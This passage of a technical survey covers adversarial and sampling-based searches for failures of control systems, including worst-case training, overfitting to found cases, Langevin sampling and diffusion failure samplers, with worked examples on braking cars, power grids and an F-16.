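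Lanier and colleagues instead set a threshold, $\lambda$, on the best achievable return. Their adversary is trained to make the agent fail, but it receives a large penalty if it picks a case in which no policy could reach $\lambda$. In the lava world, this method kept the goals on the platform and gave the best worst-case result over solvable goals, ahead of regret. The method also did well on three simulated robots, for several values of $\lambda$.

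The method estimates what is achievable by training a separate policy for each case. If this training fails on a solvable case, the adversary is penalized for choosing that case and learns to avoid it. Setting $\lambda$ too high also teaches the adversary to avoid cases that are difficult but manageable. On So and colleagues' one-legged robot, the method didn't concentrate its training on the gap, although the robot could learn to recover there.

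### Plausible and relevant states

An adversary could also favour likely initial states, for example by adding the logarithm of their probability to the loss. This helps if the worst states are physically absurd, but an unlikely state may still be solvable. In So and colleagues' falling task, the impossible positions are 999 times as likely as the hard ones. Weighting by probability would therefore lead the adversary back to the impossible positions, and it would miss the avoidable failures that start from the hard ones.

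Another option is to confine the adversary to states that the system reaches. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) similarly recommend making learned simulators most accurate in the states that near-optimal or adversarial policies visit. For initial states, the result depends heavily on whose visits we count. If a car always starts at least 35 m from the wall and brakes from there, it is going at most 9.2 m/s when it is 21 m away. An adversary confined to this car's own runs would never try 14 m/s at that distance. But a human driver might hand over control in that state, and the car could still stop with 1.4 m to spare if it braked at once.

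It is safer to exclude a state only if the controller fails from it even under generous assumptions. For example, if we aren't sure how hard the car can brake, we can assume a deceleration of 5.5 m/s². Stopping from 15 m/s then takes 20.5 m, so we can exclude (20, 15). This test never excludes a solvable state as long as the car can't brake harder than we assumed. It does leave some infeasible states in $X_0$, such as (21, 15), and these would still dominate a maximum. They do less harm when the loss is the mean penalty over stored cases. The crash from (21, 15) adds a constant to the car's mean penalty and nothing to its gradient in $k$, so training can continue to improve the other cases.

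## Overfitting to the worst cases found

Removing the infeasible states makes the worst-case loss a fair target, but the training program still sees only the cases that the search brings back. If the controller has a low loss on those cases and a high loss elsewhere in $X_0$, it has overfitted to them. For a set $S$ of found cases, the size of the problem is

$$G = W(\theta) - \max_{x \in S} L(\theta, x)$$

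We can't compute this gap without knowing $W$, but any later test that finds a higher loss gives a lower bound on it.

A controller that passes the hardest cases may still fail easier ones, because each case was the hardest only for the controller that the search attacked.

### The smallest example

Let the loss be $L = (\theta + x)^2$, with both $\theta$ and $x$ between −1 and 1. Suppose each round trains only on the latest worst case:

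| Round | Case found | $\theta$ after training | Loss on that case | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x = 1$ | −1 | 0 | 4, at $x = -1$ |
| 2 | $x = -1$ | 1 | 0 | 4, at $x = 1$ |
| 3 | $x = 1$ | −1 | 0 | 4, at $x = -1$ |

As in the two-post example, the cycle never ends. The search finds the true worst case every time, and training reduces the loss on that case to zero, but the worst-case loss after every round is still 4, the highest value that any $\theta$ in the range can give.

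If the program keeps both cases, their mean loss is $\theta^2 + 1$. This is lowest at $\theta = 0$, where the worst-case loss is 1. No controller can do better, because the adversary can always choose an $x$ of size 1 with the same sign as $\theta$, which gives a loss of $(|\theta| + 1)^2$.

Smaller updates also help. If each round takes one gradient step with a step size of 0.01 instead of training to the minimum, $\theta$ moves towards zero and then stays within about 0.02 of it. The worst-case loss then remains below 1.05, even though the program never stores a case.

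### Three causes

The first cause is a local search that misses failures. Suppose training has reached $\theta = -0.9$. The loss has a low peak of 0.01 at $x = 1$ and a high peak of 3.61 at $x = -1$. A climb from a random starting point ends at the low peak only 5% of the time. But if the program saves time by starting each search from the previous worst case, $x = 1$, it will report 0.01 every time. The image classifier that resisted a one-step attack but not a seven-step one is an extreme example of training against a weak search.

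Another cause is forgetting, which produces the cycle in the table even though the search finds the right cases.

Finally, the stored cases may be too few or too similar. With $x = 1$ and $x = 0.8$ stored, the mean loss is lowest at $\theta = -0.9$. Both stored cases then have a loss of 0.01, while the true worst-case loss is 3.61. Adding ten more cases between 0.8 and 1 would hardly change this.

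The number of cases needed depends on how flexible the controller is. The braking car can't overfit in this way as long as $k$ is its only parameter, because raising $k$ never reduces the margin of any run. If the car instead has a separate braking distance for each 1 m/s band of speed, all starting at 18 m, the search finds the crash at 15 m/s and training raises only the top band, to 23 m. A car at just under 14 m/s still brakes at 18 m but needs 19.6 m, so it overshoots by almost 1.6 m. A neural network falls between these two controllers, because training on one speed affects its behaviour at nearby speeds, but not always in the right direction.

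Dawson and Fan designed their stored-counterexample algorithm with the risk of overfitting in mind. Storing counterexamples helps against forgetting and lack of variety, but the store can't include failures that the search never finds.

### A power grid that looked secure

Dawson and Fan measured the gap on electricity grids in *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help* (2023). A grid operator chooses a dispatch, which sets each generator's power output and voltage. The dispatch should keep the grid within its limits even if transmission lines fail. The adversary chooses an outage by setting the strength of each line, from fully working to out of service.

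The severity of an outage under a given dispatch is the cost of generation plus a heavily weighted penalty for breaking the limits on generators, demand or voltage. The adversary maximises severity plus the logarithm of the outage's probability, because some outages, such as cutting every line, would be very severe but extremely unlikely.

The program optimised ten outages from different starting points. It alternated between changing the dispatch to reduce their average severity and changing the outages to make them worse. On test networks with 14 and 57 nodes, it settled on a dispatch that had the same low cost under all ten outages, so an operator could easily have concluded that the grid was secure.

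Dawson and Fan then tested the dispatch against a million random outages. On the 14-node network, 17.7% of them were worse than anything the adversary had predicted. Ten random outages would have had an 86% chance of including at least one of these, so on this network ten random tests would have given a better warning than ten optimised ones.

The adversary's objective may explain part of the gap, since it could favour a likely outage over a more severe one. But the outages the adversary missed made up more than a sixth of all random draws, so they were common enough to matter.

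Their alternative uses Langevin sampling to spread the outages over many severe possibilities. The worst outage this method predicted was the complete loss of one line and the partial loss of another, and none of the million random outages was worse. With one to four lines out, violations of the grid's limits were 7 to 11 times rarer than under the first dispatch.

The safer dispatch cost more on average. The method took 142 seconds for a network of 14 nodes and 1,438 seconds for one of 57, about ten times as long for a network four times as large. That growth is a concern for real grids, which have thousands of nodes. The method samples the dispatch as well as the outages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the more varied outages.

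Adversarial optimisation can still be useful despite this result. Donti, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, used projected gradient ascent to find outages. Their dispatches had three to four times fewer violations under triple outages than those from an ordinary solver. They caution that success probably depends heavily on the strength of the attacks, and that checking every possible outage is generally impossible on networks of the size they studied.

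A dispatch is a fixed plan rather than a feedback controller, and this study involves no rollout over time, so the 17.7% figure cannot be used to estimate how often a robot would fall. The same training loop applies to robots, alternating between improving a design and running local gradient searches for bad conditions. Contacts and long products of Jacobians often make a robot's loss harder to search than a grid's, so there is little reason to expect a smaller gap for robots.

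### Populations of adversaries

A learned adversary can cause the same problem. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. A deterministic adversary always pushes the same way in a given state, so the robot learns to lean against that push. It may then fall if the wind stops or comes from the other side.

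In the smallest example, an adversary that always plays the same value, either $x = 1$ or $x = -1$, drives $\theta$ to one end of its range. If the adversary instead chooses between the two values at random with equal probability, the best response is $\theta = 0$. A single standard learned adversary can't represent this random choice between two complete strategies, but a group of them can.

Vinitsky and colleagues train one controller against several adversaries, each starting from different random parameters. Each run uses one randomly chosen adversary, and no other adversary learns from that run. If the controller specialises against one adversary, another can exploit the resulting weakness. The ISAACS leaderboard has a similar purpose but keeps copies of past policies, whereas these adversaries all continue to learn.

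Overfitting was first measured by swapping adversaries between training runs that differed only in random seed. Controllers trained against one adversary scored well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs, even though all the adversaries had the same limits. Controllers trained against three adversaries still scored well after the swap. However, each of those scores is an average over three adversaries, which could hide one bad result, and the adversaries in the groups of three may have been weaker.

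For that reason, Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the controllers on eight held-out tasks with altered friction, which the adversaries could not have produced. The table shows the mean reward over ten seeds:

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
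| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The population made a large difference for the one-legged robot Hopper, a modest difference for Half-Cheetah and almost none for Ant. Domain randomisation did best on two robots but badly on Half-Cheetah, where the controller learned to do well at low friction by sacrificing performance in all other conditions. Changing the range of friction values fixed this.

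Larger populations of adversaries aren't necessarily better. The total number of simulation steps was fixed, so each adversary in a larger group had less training. Test reward on Hopper peaked at three adversaries and then roughly declined up to eleven, the largest number tried. These rewards are averages, so they show that the controllers generalise better but don't measure how bad their worst runs are.

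### Every controller against every adversary

A table of results for every pairing of controller and adversary shows forgetting. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) built such tables for a simulated wind farm with two turbines in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*. The controller turns the turbines slightly away from the wind so that the front one disturbs the air behind it less. The adversary falsifies the sensor readings, for example by up to 10° for wind direction and 4 m/s for wind speed.

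The experiments compared three ways of training. In the first, the "arms race", each new controller trained only against the latest adversary. The second kept all the earlier adversaries and added ordinary sensor noise, and the third trained one controller and one adversary at the same time.

The arms race produced clear forgetting in the controllers. The one from round 6 did badly with ordinary noise, and the one from round 9 did badly with perfect sensors. There was forgetting in the adversaries too. In both schemes that trained in rounds, later adversaries did less harm than the first one to a conventional controller that none of them had trained against. If the latest adversary does little harm to a controller, that may therefore mean only that the adversary has specialised in attacking a different one.

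Quick and colleagues then picked the best controller from each scheme and tested it against the strongest adversaries. In their worst pairings, the arms-race controller from round 7 still produced 7.9% more power than turbines that simply face the wind, while a controller trained on random sensor noise lost 39%.

Surprisingly, the scheme that discarded old adversaries beat the one that kept them. This is weak evidence against keeping old cases, because Quick and colleagues warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results, and because the worst pairing covers only a few selected adversaries. In the full arms-race table, adversaries consistently beat the controllers from their own round. The more dependable lesson is to choose a controller from the whole table instead of taking the one from the last round.

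### Why searched cases carry no guarantee

Statistical learning theory has many bounds on the difference between performance on training data and on new data. The standard ones assume that the training cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new cases. The share of cases that fail in such a sample estimates the share that fail overall, and the bound limits how far off that estimate can be.

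Cases found by search violate this assumption. Each case depends on the controller used in the search, and that controller depends on all the earlier cases. The cases also cluster where earlier controllers failed. The share of stored cases that now pass therefore doesn't estimate the share of $X_0$ that would pass. In the grid study, the dispatch handled all ten stored outages, but more than a sixth of the random outages were worse.

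Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, show how to train on bad cases and still get a bound. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a pool of $N$ independent random cases, each an initial state with a sequence of disturbances.
2. Run the current controller on the whole pool.
3. Move the worst failure from the pool to the training set, and retrain the controller on that set.
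4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every case left in the pool passes.

The cases left in the pool act much like a test set, because training never used them, so they can be used to bound the controller's failure probability. The bound is weaker than one from a real test set because the program searched the whole pool to choose the training cases, and it weakens further with each case chosen. If training uses 10 cases from a pool of 1,000, the bound is about 2.2% with 95% confidence.

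A fresh test of 1,000 random cases with no failures would give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, so it is the better choice when simulation takes little compute. The pool method is most useful when the cases are expensive recordings from a real system. The theorem allows any retraining step, even one that includes a gradient search, as long as it doesn't use the cases still in the pool.

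### What fresh random tests show

Suppose a finished controller fails from a share $p$ of initial states, weighted by how likely they are. The chance that $N$ independent random tests all pass is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If $p$ were any larger, we would have seen a failure at least 95% of the time, so $N$ safe runs bound the failure rate at about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. The earlier figure of 300,000 runs for a rate of one in 100,000 comes from this rule. If one of the runs fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/N$, and with two failures it is about $6.3/N$.

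Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that finding none also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. In simulation, too, a check can miss a collision that happens between two recorded states.

By the same rule, with 95% confidence, no more than about $3/N$ of initial states have a loss above the highest one seen in the test. For the sampled grid dispatch, at most about three random outages in a million are worse than predicted. But the rule doesn't limit how bad those outages can be, so random testing never bounds $W$.

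The test has to run the final controller on new states. If a team tests 20 controllers that all fail slightly more often than the bound allows, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To allow for 20 attempts, the team would have to use a bound of about $6/N$ instead of $3/N$. The test states also have to be drawn from the conditions in which the controller will work.

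Random restarts of a gradient search are independent, although the points along each climb are not. If 300 restarts all end without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the search would reach a failure from less than 1% of $X_0$. Failing states must also make up less than 1% of $X_0$, because a search that starts from a failure has already found it. But if each climb takes 50 rollouts, the 300 restarts use 15,000 rollouts, and 15,000 random tests without a failure would lower the bound on failing states to 0.02%. Random tests are therefore much better for showing that failures are rare, although a search is usually better at finding a failure that exists.

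### A testing protocol

A good test of a finished controller combines both and checks for each cause of overfitting:

1. Fix the parameters and rerun every stored case, including those from the earliest rounds. A failure here usually means that the controller has forgotten something.
2. Repeat the training search with at least ten times as many restarts, all from new random points. A new failure means that training stopped too early or used too few restarts.
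3. Run a different kind of search, such as Bayesian optimisation or a newly trained adversary. A failure that only this search finds points to a blind spot in the first one.
4. Run $N$ random initial states that no earlier step has used, with $N$ equal to 3 divided by the highest acceptable failure rate.
5. Report the highest loss from each step next to the highest loss that the training search reported. The difference is a lower bound on how much training overestimated the controller's safety.

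A recent example of the third step is *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who froze each trained controller and continued to optimise an adversary against it. Their own method, which weakens the adversary when the robot is already close to falling, had the highest mean reward on all four tasks. However, its lead over the runner-up was smaller than the spread across the five seeds on every task, so the ranking is uncertain. They don't report rewards against the original training adversaries alongside these results, so we can't calculate the gap between the two.

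Tuning needs its own data, because using the final random test to choose between settings turns that test into training data. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore chose their training settings on one group of altered environments and reported results on another.

If any step finds a failure, the program can add it to the store and resume training. The next evaluation then needs new random states, because a controller corrected on the old ones would pass them even if it had not improved elsewhere.

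## Sampling many failures instead of climbing to one

The grid dispatch that passed ten optimised outages did badly in random tests, and sampling a wide range of outages produced a safer dispatch. A controller's adversary can similarly collect a varied set of failures that are severe enough to matter and likely enough to happen, instead of climbing to the single highest loss.

### Risk-adjusted loss

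To weigh severity against likelihood, the adversary needs a prior $p_0(x_0)$, a probability density that describes how often each initial state occurs. (In this section, $x_0$ includes any disturbances the adversary controls.) Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, add the logarithm of the prior to the loss, as in the grid study, and call the result the risk-adjusted cost:

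$$L(\theta, x_0) + \log p_0(x_0)$$

They then sample from a target distribution proportional to its exponential:

$$p(x_0) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(x_0)\, e^{L(\theta, x_0)}$$

where $Z$ makes the total probability 1. We can derive this formula from a trade-off. Suppose the adversary may choose any distribution $q$ of cases. Its score is the average loss under $q$, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from the prior, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The score is

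$$\mathbb{E}_q[L] - \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q}{p_0}\right] = \log Z - \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q}{p}\right]$$

The last term is the divergence of $q$ from $p$. It is never negative and is zero only if $q = p$, so the target distribution has the highest score.

If the initial speed of the braking car with $k = 18$ follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 m/s and a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the car crashes in about one in 3,100 random runs. It hits the wall from any speed above 13.4 m/s. Multiplying this prior by $e^L$ gives another normal distribution, with a mean of 12.5 m/s and a standard deviation of about 1.1 m/s, cut off at the edges of $X_0$. About a fifth of its samples are crashes, and most of the rest are near misses. For example, the car stops 2.4 m from the wall when it starts at 12.5 m/s, and this near miss is about 12 times as likely to be sampled as the worst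 crash, which starts at 15 m/s.

This balance depends on the units of the loss. If we measured the loss in centimetres, it would be 100 times larger, and nearly every sample would be within 0.02 m/s of 15 m/s. The designer can therefore set how much severity counts by multiplying the loss by a constant before taking the exponential.

### A climb with noise

We usually can't draw from the target distribution directly, because computing $Z$ means integrating over all of $X_0$. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids this with a random walk that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its probability. Dawson and Fan use a version called the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which repeats three operations:

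1. Move from the current point $x$ along the gradient of the risk-adjusted loss, multiplied by a step size $\tau$.
2. Add random noise to get a proposed point $x'$.
3. Accept $x'$ with a certain probability, and otherwise stay at $x$.

The proposal is

$$x' = x + \tau \nabla \log p(x) + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 2\tau I)$$

and the probability of accepting it is

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)\, q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

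where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the density of proposing $x'$ from $x$. The constant $Z$ cancels, so the program needs only the loss, the prior and their gradients. Without the noise and the acceptance test, MALA is ordinary gradient ascent. Without the gradient, it becomes random-walk Metropolis–Hastings, which works with any simulator.

A one-dimensional example shows how the noise helps. Let

$$U(x) = x^4 - 0.5x^3 - x^2$$

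be the negative of the risk-adjusted loss, so that the worst cases are the low points of $U$. It has a shallow minimum of −0.128 at $x = -0.544$ and a deeper one of −0.519 at $x = 0.919$, with a hump of height 0 between them at $x = 0$. Gradient descent with small steps from any negative $x$ ends at −0.544 and stays there.

Now suppose MALA is at −0.544 with $\tau = 0.1$. The gradient is zero, so the proposal is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.45, and it lands beyond the hump about 11% of the time. If it lands at 0.2, the target density there is 0.92 times the density at −0.544. A proposal back to −0.544 is 0.85 times as likely as the outward one, because the gradient at 0.2 points away from −0.544. MALA therefore accepts the move with probability 0.92 × 0.85 ≈ 0.78, and from there the gradient leads it towards 0.919. Over a long run, about 63% of its samples have a positive $x$.

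Multiplying $U$ by 10 raises that share to 97%, but it also makes the hump 10 times as high. The typical time to cross a hump grows roughly with the exponential of its height, which is 3.6 when $U$ is multiplied by 10 and about 360,000 when it is multiplied by 100. A sharper target therefore concentrates on the worst failure but makes that failure much harder to reach from anywhere else.

### Predicting and repairing

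Dawson and Fan use the same sampler for the controller. Their algorithm keeps one population of candidate designs and another of predicted failures, each with 5 or 10 members. A design can be the parameters of a neural network or the waypoints of a path. Designs have their own prior, which gives low probability to unacceptable ones.

1. Draw both populations from their priors.
2. Move each design by several MALA steps, using the target $p_0(\theta)\, e^{-\lambda \bar L(\theta)}$, where $\bar L$ is the mean loss over the current failures.
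3. Pick the design that does best against those failures.
4. Move each failure by several MALA steps, using the target $p_0(x_0)\, e^{\lambda L(\theta, x_0)}$ for the chosen design.
5. Increase $\lambda$ and return to 2.
6. In the last few rounds, leave out the noise and follow the gradient alone.
7. Return the best design and the final failures.

The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, a technique called tempering. When $\lambda$ is small, the humps between failures are low, so the population can spread out before the target becomes sharp. Dawson and Fan include tempering as a precaution but report that none of their problems needed it. They call the final noiseless phase quenching and say it noticeably lowers the final cost without making the failures less varied.

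Alternating the updates keeps the predicted failures relevant, because a repair can make the old ones harmless. But the populations have a fixed size and keep no record of past failures, unlike Dawson and Fan's earlier method, which stored counterexamples. An old failure can therefore return undetected if no member of the population is near it.

The printed pseudocode also differs from the paper's description of how the failures move, because it scores each failure by the lowest loss that any candidate design has on it. In the two-post example, a population containing $\theta = 3$ and $\theta = -3$ would look safe from both starting points, although each design hits one of the posts. Scoring failures against the single best design, as in the list above, avoids this.

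### A test on 100,000 random cases

Dawson and Fan compared their algorithm with domain randomisation and with alternating gradient descent, which improves a population of designs and a population of failures without adding noise. Every method had the same population sizes and simulation budget. The main tasks involved a team of robots searching for hidden robots, a swarm of drones staying in radio contact in an unknown wind, and a power grid. They then ran each final design on 100,000 random cases and compared the costs with those of the failures its method had predicted.

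On the drone and grid tasks, both baselines wrongly indicated that all the predicted failures had been repaired, although many random cases were much worse. Only the sampling algorithm, with or without gradients, accurately predicted the worst costs in the random test.

The baselines did better on the search task. Alternating descent predicted a useful set of failures, and its designs were only slightly worse than those from sampling. Domain randomisation predicted the failures poorly, but its designs were at least as good. It sometimes had a lower average cost on other tasks too, probably because it trains on easier cases. On the grid, sampling again produced a safer but more expensive dispatch. Dawson and Fan suggest training on a mixture of predicted failures and random cases, which seems sensible given these results.

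The 100,000 cases come from the same prior that guides the sampler, so they test its predictions only for fairly likely failures.

Gradients made the sampler converge in fewer than half as many iterations on several tasks, but computing them typically made each iteration two to three times slower. The time saved may therefore be small on the smaller tasks. Gradients helped more in higher dimensions.

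### An F-16 close to the ground

Another of Dawson and Fan's tasks is closer to the problem of worst initial states. An F-16 fighter jet has to pull out of a dive before it hits the ground. An existing controller can't do this from every initial state in the range, so Dawson and Fan add a neural network that takes effect below a certain altitude. Training adjusts the network and the altitude threshold, about 1,800 parameters in all.

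The adversary chooses five numbers: the initial altitude, roll, pitch, roll rate and pitch rate. Each has a normal prior. The mean altitude is 1,500 ft with a standard deviation of 200 ft, and the mean pitch is 36° nose-down with a standard deviation of 22.5°. A simulated run lasts 15 seconds, in steps of a hundredth of a second, unless the jet crashes or leaves the range in which the aerodynamic model is accurate. The cost is

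$$\frac{[200 - \min_t h_t]_+}{10} + \text{a small penalty for large angles}$$

where $h_t$ is the altitude in feet and $[\cdot]_+$ is a smooth version of $\max(0, \cdot)$. The minimum is also smooth.

A crash adds about 20 to the cost, which multiplies the target density by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. This outweighs the low prior probability of an initial state six standard deviations from the mean. The target distribution doesn't take feasibility into account, so some of the high-density initial states may be ones from which no controller could save the jet. Dawson and Fan give no separate figures for the F-16 in their discussion of results, so the task is more useful as an example of how to set up such a problem than as evidence that the method solves it.

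### RADIUM and controllers that use cameras

In *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) extend the algorithm to controllers that receive camera images. The gradient then has to pass from the state through the rendered image and the neural network to the next action. The main difficulty is that a pixel's value jumps when one object moves in front of another. They wrote their own renderer, which approximates the gradient of each ray of light, and they suggest blurring the scene to smooth out the jumps. Rendering makes gradients slow to compute. For a drone flying between obstacles, a run took 0.39 seconds without gradients and 1.77 seconds with them.

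RADIUM also changes the target distribution by adding a threshold $L^*$, the loss at which a run counts as a failure:

$$p(x_0) \propto p_0(x_0)\, e^{-[L^* - L(\theta, x_0)]_+}$$

Below the threshold, a higher loss makes a state more likely to be sampled. Above it, a higher loss can increase the density by a factor of at most 2.7, so the prior largely determines which failures appear. The sampled failures are therefore more representative, but a catastrophe gets little more weight than a minor collision.

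The experiments covered 12 environments, with 1,000 random test cases for each controller. On the tasks without cameras, RADIUM had lower failure rates than alternating gradient descent, domain randomisation and a black-box adversary called Learning to Collide, when compared with methods that had the same access to gradients. On the camera tasks, both versions of RADIUM did well, but alternating gradient descent did no better than the black-box adversary, possibly because the image gradients were poor. Dawson and colleagues attribute RADIUM's success on these tasks partly to MALA's acceptance test, which can reject a large step caused by a bad gradient.

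They argue that variety prevents overfitting. The lower failure rates support this, but they don't isolate the effect of variety, because RADIUM also adds noise to the controller's updates and keeps the new controller close to the original. A better test would retrain the same controller in the same way on a varied set of failures and on a narrow one. An ablation in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) offers some related evidence. That method trains a controller against a learned adversary and also samples simulated dynamics with exponential weights that favour the harder ones. Removing either part made the controller less robust outside its training conditions, and removing both made it the least robust.

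The main hardware test used a car at one-tenth scale that had to overtake two others, guided by a depth camera. The failures RADIUM predicted in simulation also happened on the real car. Dawson and colleagues then retrained the controller entirely in simulation and tested both versions in random conditions:

| Controller | Failures in simulation | Failures on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% of 1,000 runs | 25% of 20 runs |
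| Retrained | 0.6% of 1,000 runs | 5% of 20 runs |

The improvement in simulation is clear. On the real car, failures fell from five to one, but a result at least this favourable would occur about 9% of the time if the two controllers were equally good. The reported fivefold improvement in safety is therefore very uncertain.

The original controller also failed far more often on the real car than in simulation, and the difference is too large to be chance. The simulator was accurate enough for finding useful repairs but not for predicting the failure rate. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) addresses this kind of gap by combining simulated data with a few runs on the real robot.

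### What the convergence theorem covers

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2018) make the theoretical case for sampling in *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization*. They study functions that are bowl-shaped outside a ball of radius $R$ but can have many local minima inside it. For some of these functions, the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the dimension $d$ for any optimiser that uses only values and derivatives, but only polynomially for Langevin sampling.

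The sampler is faster because it doesn't have to find the lowest point if the region around it contains little probability. An optimiser does, and a ball in high dimensions has room for exponentially many small regions, any of which may contain that point. Ma, Chen and colleagues also show that the advantage disappears if we sharpen the target until its samples are close to the optimum, since the bound for Langevin sampling then becomes exponential in $d$ too.

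Dawson and Fan apply this result to their own algorithm. Their theorem states that each round of MALA needs at most about

$$d^2 \log \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

steps, up to constants and smaller factors. Here $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. A set of failures with a target probability below $\varepsilon$ can therefore be missing from the samples altogether without violating the guarantee.

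The theorem requires $m > L$, where $m$ is the minimum curvature of the prior's negative logarithm outside the ball, and $L$ here is a smoothness constant that limits the curvature of the loss. Contact between rigid objects breaks the smoothness assumption, as Dawson and Fan acknowledge, but $m > L$ is very restrictive even for a smooth loss. The negative logarithm of a normal prior with standard deviation $\sigma$ has curvature $1/\sigma^2$ everywhere. If that exceeds $L$, the risk-adjusted loss curves downwards everywhere and has only one peak, which plain gradient ascent would also find. In the car example, $m = 1$ and $L = 0.2$, and the target was a single bell curve. So with a normal prior, the condition rules out the separate failures that were the reason for sampling.

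A prior that is flat in the middle, such as a smoothed uniform distribution, does allow several peaks inside the ball. However, the full bound in the paper's appendix contains the factor

$$e^{40LR^2}$$

which the shorter version treats as a constant. Suppose a crash raises the loss by 20, as in the F-16 task, and this whole rise happens inside the ball, starting from a point where the loss is flat. Then $LR^2$ must be at least 10, and the factor is at least $e^{400}$, a number with 174 digits. In Ma, Chen and colleagues' original theorem, $L$ describes the whole target, so the exponent should include the prior's curvature as well.

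*Sharp convergence rates for Langevin dynamics in the nonconvex setting* (2018) has a similar exponential factor in its bounds, including the bound for a version of the algorithm with momentum. These are upper bounds, so a sampler may be much faster in practice, but experiments have to show this for problems with several severe failures.

### Priors, missed failures and rare disasters

The method also requires a known prior, which Dawson and Fan describe as a notable limitation. If the car's initial speeds have a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s instead of 1 m/s, crashes are about 35 times as common, but a sampler with the old prior would still generate them only rarely. The prior is hardest to estimate in its tails, where there are few observations and most failures of a good controller occur.

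A population can also miss separate failures if the humps between them are too high to cross, because each member then stays near its starting point. If a failure's basin fills 5% of the prior, ten members would miss it about 60% of the time. Tempering helps only if the target changes gradually. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) warns that abrupt changes in the relative weights of the peaks during tempering can severely hinder sampling. Another option is to give the adversary several objectives. *AED* (2025) trains driving adversaries with three rewards written by language models, one each for collisions on the left, on the right and from behind. Together they found all three types, or nearly all, in three training runs, while a single hand-written reward found fewer.

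Even a perfect sampler rarely returns severe but improbable cases. Only about 2% of samples from the car's target distribution start above 14.5 m/s, so a population of ten includes such a start about 22% of the time. A design can do well against the sampled failures and still crash from 15 m/s, so training on them no longer optimizes the strict worst case. If the controller has to be safe from every state in $X_0$, the designer should still run a direct search on the raw loss.

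### Learning to generate failures

Newer methods train a generative model to produce the failures. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, use a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a realistic sample by removing the noise in small steps. Their method, DiFS, needs no gradients from the simulator:

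1. Draw disturbances from the prior, simulate them and record the safety margins.
2. Train the model to generate disturbances that lead to a requested margin.
3. Request margins between the current threshold and failure, and simulate the results.
4. Lower the threshold so that a fixed share of the new runs falls below it, retrain the model on the runs below the old threshold, and repeat from 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

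One test used an F-16 autopilot with noise in six sensor readings at each of 200 steps, a total of 1,200 unknowns. About one random run in 9,000 ended in a crash. Each method was given 100,000 simulations. Delecki and colleagues then compared each method's samples with 1,000 crashes from a much larger set of random runs. Coverage is the share of those crashes with at least one generated sample nearby.

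| Method | Samples that crash | Coverage | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiFS | 69% | 0.98 | 7.6 |
| Cross-entropy method | 42% | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.002 | 12.9 |

The cross-entropy method fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the failures, and adaptive stress testing trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. The adversary's near-zero coverage means it kept producing nearly the same crash. On a lunar lander, 91% of its samples failed, but they covered only 3% of the true failures. The F-16 result is less informative about separate failures, because Delecki and colleagues found distinct groups of disturbances only for the lander and a pendulum. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied DiFS and adaptive stress testing to a commercial driving system. Both methods still need the prior as an input.

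*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) uses the generated failures while the car is driving. As the car approaches an intersection, the model generates 200 sequences of sensor errors that could cause a collision. The planner simulates them, keeps the 40 with the smallest margins and chooses a path that stays as far as possible from the other car in all 40. In 130,000 simulated runs, collisions fell from 29 to 11, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement did not come from driving more slowly, since the new planner and the original controller both failed to reach their destination in time in about 86% of runs. That failure rate also makes both impractical as drivers.

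Variety was again hard to preserve. A single model trained on all four directions of approach learned mostly from the direction with the most frequent collisions, so Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each direction. They also compressed each model from 1,000 denoising steps to one, which cut the time to generate 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds. For cars approaching from the north, the compressed model produced collisions almost five times as often as the original, but its coverage of the true failures fell from 0.90 to 0.20.

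## Replacing search with proof: Lyapunov functions and reachable sets

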